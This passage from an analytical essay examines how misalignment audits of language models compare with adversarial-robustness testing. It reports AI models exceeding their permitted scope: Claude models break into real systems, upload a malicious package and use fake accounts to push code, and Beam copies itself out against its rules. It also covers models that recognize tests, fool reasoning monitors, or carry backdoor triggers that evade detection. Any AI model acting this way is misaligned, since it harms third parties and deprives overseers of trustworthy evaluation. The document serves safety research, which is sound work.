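A deeper doubt is whether planted flaws resemble natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training may leave traces that make a flaw easier to find than one that emerged during ordinary training. They also instruct their target models to be PRISM-4, so it isn't clear whether such a model has an aim or plays a character that has one. This hardly matters for scoring auditors, since the behavior is there to find either way, but it matters a great deal if the score is meant to apply to models whose aims are their own.

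Jose and Stastny's results are a reason to be cautious about flaws trained into models with documents. They trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating on tests as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then endorsed this view when asked directly, in related tasks and in hostile debate. If it had really absorbed the view, learning to cheat shouldn't have made it worse in other ways, just as it hadn't when the prompt allowed cheating. But models trained on the documents ended up more misaligned than those that weren't, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs compared with 0.25 to 0.36, where higher is worse.

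Documents did steer later training as intended when they created a new association, between cheating and a particular ethical stance, instead of overriding an old one. AuditBench's flaws are probably closer to that favorable case. But the planted beliefs looked convincing in both experiments, and only the later training showed whether the documents had worked as intended.

### Models that recognize a test

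An image classifier computes the same function of the pixels in a laboratory and in a car. If AutoAttack finds an image that fools the classifier, that image will fool it anywhere, and no classifier on the leaderboard scores higher by detecting that it is being tested. A language model is also a function of its input, but that input often contains clues about whether the situation is a test, and the model can act on them. A model that behaved well whenever a scenario looked artificial, and badly otherwise, would get a perfect score on a suite of artificial-looking scenarios.

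Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, and it is usually measured by looking for remarks in which the model says so. The *Beam Model Technical Report* used a judge model to search Beam's reasoning and answers for such remarks, both in safety tests and in prompts typical of ordinary use. The rates were similar in the two settings, except in jailbreak tests, where Beam sometimes remarked that the user was attempting a jailbreak. Another open model, Inkling 1T, mentioned tests much more often. These remarks help identify contrived scenarios, but Reflection's team warns that a model's silence doesn't show that it is unaware. Discarding the audits in which Beam mentioned the test has the same limit, because audits in which it recognized the test without saying so stay in the sample.

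Reflection has also worked with the company Andon Labs to put Beam in charge of a vending business in its New York office, with real suppliers and customers. Spending caps and human approval of bank transfers limit what Beam can do, so the team records what Beam attempts as well as what happens. Andon Labs will turn selected moments into scenarios that researchers can replay many times. A single shop covers very few situations, but the scenarios will at least be based on real events.

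### Real systems mistaken for a test

Several incidents in 2026 were the reverse of the usual concern about evaluation awareness, which is that models behave better in tests than outside them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The models were instructed to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target and were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

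In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated in its reasoning. In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents to a false belief that the real systems were part of the exercise. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased toward that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that Anthropic shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said.

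The evidence for the new reading came partly from resampling, in which Anthropic's researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the transcript after editing what it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but didn't meaningfully change what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed separate copies of the model the results of its actions one at a time, without the preceding history. These copies were much more likely to recognize a real system than the model had been in the middle of the task. A long run is hard to break into separate test items because the same evidence led to different conclusions depending on what came before it.

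Two other models went wrong in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. Adding clues that nobody had authorized the attack made the model much less likely to proceed. An internal research model checked whether the internet was real, wrongly decided that it was a full replica, and stopped when it discovered the mistake. In most reruns it carried on, so it probably stopped by chance.

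Anthropic's pre-release tests did not reveal misalignment this severe. They had never included a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its permitted scope. Anthropic has since built such an exercise. In it, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%.

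The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, in this case correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The 30% figure may therefore overstate the danger. It could also understate it, if the models held back in other runs because they recognized that their restraint was being tested. Because this awareness can raise or lower a score, evaluators can't correct for it with a fixed adjustment.

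A separate incident raised the same question. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 security tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations. This time the testers had deliberately switched on internet access. In one case the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. They disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they know they are being tested.

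Anthropic has some evidence that training explains the good test scores, since adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a held-out evaluation. But a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test could also score well on that evaluation. Telling the two explanations apart requires situations that the models can't distinguish from real use.

Anthropic tested automated monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 case. The model insisted that everything was simulated, which led the monitors to conclude that no real harm was occurring. Petri's judge also reads transcripts, so a persuasive enough transcript might mislead it in the same way.

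### An outside review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) combines the company's tests into a formal argument about risk. It argues in steps that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment across all contexts is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that the expected harm from misalignment confined to certain contexts is low. A model that misbehaves only when it thinks nobody is checking would be an example of misalignment confined to certain contexts. Among the limitations, the company lists that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, and that this kind of misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

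Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities, and little to safeguards or alignment training. They considered the evidence far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

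The review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of the risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it, but redacted nothing. Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions before publication.

If the risk is low mainly because the model has limited capability, that is less reassuring with each stronger model. The doubt about detection is more basic, because a method that would report a low risk whether or not the risk was low provides no evidence. Image researchers can test for this problem by raising ε until any working attack must succeed. The nearest equivalent for misalignment is to plant a flaw and see whether the audit finds it. In AuditBench, even the best setup missed the planted flaw 42% of the time. The break-ins during security exercises are further evidence that audits can miss flaws, since Anthropic's audits had missed a severe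 one that nobody planted.

### What varied audits can find

Defenders of current practice can argue that audits don't need a formal set to be useful, and much of the evidence supports them. Twenty runs of one scenario were enough to show that Beam will copy itself out against the rules. That finding holds whatever the other 15 scenarios contained, just as a jailbreak refutes a claim of safety even when no one has defined which prompts are allowed. The auditors in AuditBench did best when another model supplied many varied prompts, and Petri caught some flaws that ordinary chat missed, so combining several methods should find more than any one of them.

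Evaluators can also search transcripts of what models have already done, which doesn't require inventing scenarios. After the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first pass flagged. This search found the four known incidents and no others as serious. An earlier search of 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four because that incident's transcripts weren't in the collection.

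Once a failure is known, evaluators can build a fixed test for it. With its rebuilt exercise, Anthropic can compare each new model with Mythos 5 in the same situation. If several companies adopted the same exercises, they would have a small agreed set. Like norm balls, that set would be a convention that someone had to propose, but developers could also train their models on it.

This reply works for finding failures, but it is a much weaker reason to trust a clean result, because variation covers only the features somebody thought to vary. Before the incidents, Anthropic's evaluators could have run thousands more security exercises without combining mixed signs of whether the setting was real with a task that had no permitted solution. A perturbation set includes every change within the bound, even those nobody has thought of.

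## Proposed substitutes for a perturbation set

The argument against rebuilding the image tools assumes that no available substitute for an agreed perturbation set can cover situations nobody thought to test. Researchers have proposed several substitutes, each restoring different features of the ε-ball.

### Descriptions of inputs

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered whether adversarial training and similar methods could completely rule out misaligned behavior while still allowing honest mistakes. One obstacle is that the adversary, which searches for inputs that make the model fail, may be unable to produce the ones that matter. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) repeats Christiano's example of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number whose prime factors nobody had found. A model that misbehaves only when its input contains those factors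 can recognize them with one multiplication, but a tester would have to factor the number to trigger the misbehavior. If someone published the factors after the model's release, the model could start to misbehave in ordinary use.

Christiano proposed letting the adversary describe an input without producing it. "The input contains the factors of RSA-2048" is a description of this kind, which he called a pseudo-input. In Hubinger's version, a description α is any condition that an input x either meets or doesn't, and the probability that a model M behaves unacceptably in deployment is approximately

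$$P(C(M,x)\mid x\sim\text{deploy})\approx\max_{\alpha}\;P(\alpha(x)\mid x\sim\text{deploy})\cdot P(C(M,x)\mid\alpha(x),\,x\sim\text{deploy})$$

C(M, x) means that M behaves unacceptably on x. The first factor on the right is the share of deployment inputs that fit the description, and the second is how often M behaves unacceptably on those inputs. The adversary looks for the description with the largest product, and training penalizes M by that product. This has the same structure as Mądry's training objective, except that the adversary searches over descriptions instead of pixel changes.

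Suppose one task in 1,000 convinces a model that nobody will read its logs, and the model falsifies records in 20% of those tasks. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.02%. This can't exceed the model's true failure rate, because it counts only failures in tasks that fit one description, here "the model believes nobody will read its logs." It equals the true rate if the description covers every failure. "Any input at all" always does, but then the failure rate among tasks that fit the description is the unknown rate the tester started with. A useful description has to be narrow enough to make that rate easier to judge.

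Auditors struggle to construct situations that a model takes to be unobserved, but an adversary can state that condition in a description. The first factor also ranks descriptions by how much they matter, somewhat as ε ranks changes by size. In Hubinger's version, a far-fetched description counts for little because few real inputs fit it. Christiano's version instead needed a rule against descriptions such as "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", which every model fails by definition.

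If someone could estimate both factors reliably, a small maximum would work as a statistical certificate, even for inputs nobody can produce. Hubinger assigns the estimates to an amplified version of the model, such as a person working with many copies of it. Estimating the first factor requires a good understanding of deployment, and that understanding might also help the model recognize when it is no longer in training. The second factor concerns inputs nobody can sample. Hubinger replies that a condition can't affect the model's behavior unless the model can test for it, so the overseer needs to consider only conditions the model knows about.

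That reply depends on inspection tools that the model can't deceive, and on an overseer that is trustworthy even though it consists partly of copies of a possibly misaligned model. Hubinger suggests using an older, trusted version of the model as the overseer and, if it finds a problem, restarting training from before the problem appeared. The plan is coherent, but it requires others to trust an estimate instead of running a check themselves.

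### Balls inside the network

Christiano also suggested letting the adversary change some of the model's internal computation. Latent adversarial training does this with an ordinary norm ball. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split a network into an early part f, which turns an input into a list of internal values, and a later part g, which turns those values into an output. Training then solves

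$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_p\le\varepsilon}L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

where θ stands for the parameters of both parts. The only difference from the usual objective is that δ is added to the internal values instead of the input. The motivation is that later layers represent concepts more compactly than raw inputs do. A small internal change might therefore activate a harmful behavior whose trigger would be very hard to find among all possible inputs.

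Limiting perturbations of a model's internal activations to size ε restores more of the features of an ε-ball than describing the allowed inputs in words does. A program can check whether a perturbation is in the set, a larger ε gives a larger set, and projected gradient descent works even for language models, because activations, unlike words, vary continuously.

Casper and colleagues tested latent training by planting backdoors, hidden behaviors that a particular trigger sets off, and then training on clean data. They also attacked the image models with 18 methods not used in training. By a measure that combines clean and robust accuracy, latent training improved resistance to these attacks 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. It had the same advantage in removing backdoors triggered by a colored patch, but only a 1.5% advantage for those triggered by natural objects. On a text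 classifier, the advantage was about 1%.

In Llama 2 7B, a small language model, latent training removed planted backdoors better with one dataset, while adversarial training on word embeddings (the network's first internal values) removed the same backdoors better with another. Each method strengthened a backdoor in some runs.

A follow-up by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), directed the internal attack toward specific harmful responses. This improved resistance to jailbreaks with far less compute than an earlier method that trained on attacked text, and it removed backdoors more effectively when their triggers were unknown.

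An internal ball is a seriously flawed test, however, because its members need not correspond to any input. The one-input network from the discussion of verification computes relu(s) and relu(s − 1), subtracts the second from the first and adds 0.5. Its output is never below 0.5. At s = 0 both internal values are zero. An internal attacker who may change each value by up to 0.6 can raise the second to 0.6 and leave the first at zero, which lowers the output to −0.1. No input produces that pair, because the second value is positive only when s is above 1, and the first is then above 1 too. The ball can also exclude internal values that real inputs produce, such as the values 2 and 1 at s = 2.

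Casper and colleagues accept the first problem because they want to prepare a model for unknown failures and don't expect a real attacker to have access to its internal values. Training against impossible states may reduce accuracy somewhat, but it can still make the model safer in states that can occur. In an evaluation, though, an internal failure isn't a counterexample that a critic can reproduce by giving the model an input. Comparing models is also difficult, because the method is sensitive to the choice of layer and Casper and colleagues find the size of an internal change hard to interpret. The same ε can mean different things in two networks whose internal values have different scales.

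### Sampling from a distribution

Another approach drops the claim about every input and limits how often failures occur among inputs drawn from a stated distribution. If the failure rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

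For 10,000 clean runs, the limit on the failure rate is about 0.03%. A model at that limit would fail about 300,000 times in a billion uses. Lowering the limit to one failure in a billion uses would take about three billion clean runs.

Hubinger gives a related formula for the chance of at least one failure. If every failure rate is equally likely beforehand and n tests have come out clean, the chance of at least one failure in the next m uses is

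$$\frac{m}{m+n+1}$$

If all failure rates are assumed equally likely before testing, then after 10,000 tests without a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% in the next 100 uses, 50% in the next 10,000 and over 99.99% in the next billion. This assumption is pessimistic for a well-trained model. But even with a better starting estimate, a short test provides little assurance about a long deployment if one failure would be unacceptable.

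### The propensity bound

Plain sampling records only whether a response was bad, so a search for bad prompts gets no guidance until it has already succeeded. The nonprofit lab Transluce addresses this with the propensity bound, which uses a second model, called the proposal, that shows the behavior more readily. In the form given by *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026), a prompt x earns the reward

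$$\lambda S+\log\frac{p_M(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}$$

The response y comes from the proposal. S is a judge's score for how well y fits the behavior, and λ sets the weight of that score. In the fraction, p_M is the probability of y under the target model, and q is its probability under the proposal. The logarithm reduces the reward for responses that are much more probable under the proposal than under the target.

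Suppose there are only two possible bad responses, which the target gives with probabilities 0.1% and 0.01%, and the proposal produces only these, each half the time. The natural logarithm of the ratio of the target's probability to the proposal's averages −7.37, which corresponds to an estimated probability of 0.063%, while the target's true probability of a bad response is 0.11%. The estimate can never exceed the true value, because the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average. A tester can therefore establish that a prompt is dangerous without waiting for the target to produce a rare response.

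Transluce trained agents to write prompts that earn a high reward. According to 3Blue1Brown's *Transluce*, a profile of the lab, the agents found models that encouraged self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts. The models tested included versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek.

The bound can guide the search for prompts, which restores one of the advantages that gradients give in a pixel ball. It can refute a claim that a model is safe but can't establish one, because a low value may mean only that the prompt writer or the proposal was poor. It also doesn't measure how often people will write such prompts. Schwettmann (2025), in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, acknowledges this gap and says that Transluce is building simulated users to help fill it.

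### Forecasting rare behavior

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, also measure probabilities instead of single outcomes, but use them to predict failures that haven't appeared in testing. They give each test prompt an elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the behavior being tested. Most of these probabilities are tiny, so the risk comes mainly from the few highest. If Q(n) is the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, they find that −log Q(n) usually falls by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold.

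For instance, suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁴. If the exponent keeps halving with each tenfold increase in rarity, the probability will be at least 10⁻² for one prompt in 10,000 and at least 10⁻¹ for one in 100,000. A tester with 1,000 prompts, none of which has produced a visible failure, could then forecast that a deployment with 100,000 prompts will include one that fails about a tenth of the time.

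Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest values in the test. In trials that used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the actual value. To test misaligned choices, the team also wrote 100,000 system prompts that gave a model various jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. When no prompt in the test had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, the errors were 14 and 18 points, respectively.

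The forecast by Jones and colleagues is the most direct attempt to turn a clean test result into a numerical statement about misalignment. But a multiple-choice answer may not match what the model would do in a long task, and the forecast requires a smooth trend. A model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048 could have an elicitation probability of zero on every test prompt, which leaves no trend to extend. Jones and colleagues also assume that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution.

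### Estimating a failure nobody has found

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) suggests a way to catch a model that behaves well only in training. The tester would choose a distribution wide enough to give every possible deployment input some probability, then estimate the chance of a catastrophic output under that distribution.

If the wide distribution gives every input at least a thousandth of its deployment probability, the failure rate in deployment is at most a thousand times the rate under the wide distribution. This bound doesn't require knowing the deployment distribution exactly. But for it to guarantee a deployment failure rate below one in a billion, the rate under the wide distribution must be below one in a trillion, which is far too low to measure by plain sampling.

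Wu and Hilton compare two ways to estimate such rates. Importance sampling draws from another distribution q, in which the failure is common, and corrects for the change:

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[\text{failure}]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{failure on }x]\right]$$

If a trigger word appears in one prompt in a million under p, the tester can sample so that half the prompts contain it. Each failure then counts as 0.000001/0.5, or two millionths. If the model fails whenever the word appears, the average is the correct rate of one in a million. To do this, the tester must already be able to find the failures.

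Activation extrapolation doesn't need an example. In one version, the tester records a network's final internal values on ordinary samples and splits each record into two parts. Assuming the parts vary independently, the tester combines every first part with every second part. 65,536 samples yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones this way, enough to estimate probabilities that couldn't be estimated from the original samples alone.

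They tested both approaches on networks of one to four layers, using target outputs with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Importance sampling was more accurate. They still favor more work on extrapolation because of cases like SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is infeasible, but anyone can estimate the probability of that output by treating the function as random.

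The experiments are far from the intended use, because each "behavior" was a single token and each prompt was a string of independently drawn tokens. A wide distribution over whole situations, with documents and tools, would be harder to write down. A program would also need a definition of catastrophe strict enough that a model couldn't meet it by accident.

### Certificates over prompt distributions

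Published certificates for language models use narrower distributions. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for defining them. In one example, questions that invite harmful answers form a network, with lines connecting questions that have similar meanings. The program picks a random path through the network and sends the model the questions along it in one conversation. A standard statistical method then uses the number of failures across many independent conversations to calculate a range that contains the true failure rate with, for instance, 95% confidence.

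The distribution restores much of what a leaderboard needs, since everyone can sample from it and score the results with the same fixed judging rule. It can also include long conversations. Chaudhary and colleagues argue that statistical guarantees of this kind are the strongest attainable for deployed systems, because network verification doesn't scale to them and outsiders often can't access the weights.

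Their guarantee is weaker than a smoothing certificate, though both come from random samples, because it applies only to the average over the chosen distribution. An attacker can pick the worst prompt in that distribution every time.

The most striking results so far show that models are unsafe. Chaudhary and colleagues found with 95% confidence that Qwen-3 4B has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under an adversarial distribution. *BEAVER* (2025) computes bounds on a model's output probabilities for each prompt and samples prompts to draw conclusions about a whole distribution. It counts a prompt as risky if the model has more than a 10% chance of revealing an email address from a leaked collection. Using 300 prompts, it found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the distribution was risky for each of five models. But the models' estimated ranges overlapped,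 so the test couldn't rank them.

Sampling from a well-behaved model may turn up no harmful responses, in which case the lower bound on the probability of one is zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) improves this bound for a single prompt by treating all possible responses as a branching tree, with a probability on each next token. Any search method can look for harmful branches, and the total probability of those it finds is a valid lower bound. Like an attack on an image classifier, this method can show that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe.

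A formally defined distribution can still produce unusual prompts. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) turn random numbers into prompts by picking the nearest tokens in another language model, then search for severe behavior in stages. If a tester keeps the worst 10% of 100 prompts at each of three stages, generating new ones around them each time, and 20 of the last 100 cross the final threshold, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 0.02%. The method found severe cases with as few as 200 evaluations, but the only behaviors tested were excessive length and repetition. The results varied substantially with the model that supplied the tokens, and Eshra and colleagues say the estimates don't represent rates in real use.

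### When deployment differs from the tests

OpenAI tries to solve this problem by drawing its tests from deployment. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take real ChatGPT conversations, remove an older model's last reply and have a new model write another. Automatic graders count the bad replies, and the team repeats the count on real traffic after release. The study covered 20 kinds of misbehavior and about 1.3 million conversations.

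OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a simulation whose predictions can be checked against real outcomes, which is true of few other safety tests. The predictions had a median error of a factor of 1.5. For misbehaviors whose frequency changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time in categories where a comparison was possible, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. The simulated conversations also looked natural to GPT-5.2, which classified 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and nearly all traditional evaluations.

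For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies of "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The real figure was 35.2. They trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software, not to changes in what users wrote. With a perfect copy of the software, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Across all 20 categories, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming each rate would stay the same, partly because many rates had barely changed.

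The method also has limits, not all of which better software could remove. OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviors rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. It regenerates only one reply per conversation, and old conversations can't include opportunities that arise only when a model gets new tools or powers. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that their forecasts would stay accurate after a sudden change of that sort.

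A difference between test and deployment can matter more for misalignment than for ordinary mistakes, because a model might deliberately act on it. Hubinger points out that a statistical guarantee that assumes the two are the same fails if the model can detect any difference, such as the date. A calculator-hacking model doesn't need to wait for particular conditions, so it is a much easier case than a model that does.

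A distribution is therefore a good substitute for a perturbation set when the goal is to measure common behavior and compare models. For a rare, deliberate failure, the wide distribution that Wu and Hilton describe has the right form, but nobody has shown that it works beyond very small models.

### All inputs and a list of forbidden outcomes

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues do without a special set of inputs altogether. Their co-authors include Christian Szegedy, who helped discover adversarial examples, and Clark Barrett, who helped build Reluplex. The proposal has three parts:

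- **A world model** is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- **A safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

This approach generalizes the aircraft and controller proofs from the verification competition and, like them, needs neither a perturbation ball nor an inherited label. If it worked, it would restore the strongest form of proof. The verifier also wouldn't have to determine the system's aims, because if no permitted output can cause a forbidden effect, even a misaligned system can't cause one.

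The difficulty then lies in the first two parts. "The model never misleads its supervisors" is not easy to formalize, unlike "No process except the logger may write to this file", and a misaligned model could do harm that the specification leaves out. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that proofs apply to mathematical models, not to the world, and that nobody has detailed enough models or measurements of bodies and societies to prove much about serious threats. Making proofs easier to produce wouldn't remove this objection, because someone must still choose the assumptions.

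Dalrymple and colleagues allow the world model to be imperfect. It can include uncertainty, the guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm, and a monitor can switch to a simpler, safer system when events stop matching the model. This reply is persuasive for a power grid or a chip design, where engineers already have good models, but much less so for the general assistants that misalignment evaluators mostly test, which can write anything to anyone.

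### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A result from cryptography limits what any verifier could do with an arbitrary network. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a dishonest trainer who delivers a classifier to a customer. The trainer adds a step that checks whether small details of the input, such as the last digits of its values, form a valid digital signature of the rest. If they do, the classifier gives whatever label the trainer wants, and otherwise it behaves normally.

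Anyone with the secret signing key can add a valid signature to an input by altering it slightly. Forging a signature without the key is infeasible, so a customer who can only query the original and altered classifiers can't find an input on which they differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist and that the customer has realistic computing power.

A customer who could read the network might notice the signature check, so Goldwasser and colleagues prove a stronger result for two simple kinds of network. The trainer follows the normal procedure but tampers with the random numbers it uses, and even someone with the complete network and training data can't efficiently detect the backdoor. The proof assumes that particular mathematical problems are hard, and it doesn't cover the large language models in use today.

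The same construction can produce a classifier that no efficient test can distinguish from a robust one, although every input has an adversarial example close by. Under its assumptions, the result rules out an efficient method that certifies every robust network and never certifies one with such a backdoor. The certificates for images are consistent with this, because a verifier may return "unknown" and randomized smoothing certifies a new classifier built from the original.

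It also shows how a low failure probability can mislead. Random text almost never contains a valid signature, so a tester who correctly estimated the probability of failure under most wide distributions would find it close to zero, even though the person with the key could cause a failure at will.

Guaranteed safe AI can avoid part of this problem by checking a system's outputs, as the filter for the word "purple" did, instead of proving that its network contains no trigger. But this works only if someone can define every forbidden output, so the specification problem remains.

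The theorem implies much less about misalignment that nobody planted. It assumes a trainer who chooses a secret key and builds the trigger around it, and it gives no reason to expect ordinary training to produce anything similar. A capable model disposed to avoid detection could use a cue like the factors of RSA-2048, which are easy to recognize and hard to produce, but whether training leads to such models is an empirical question.
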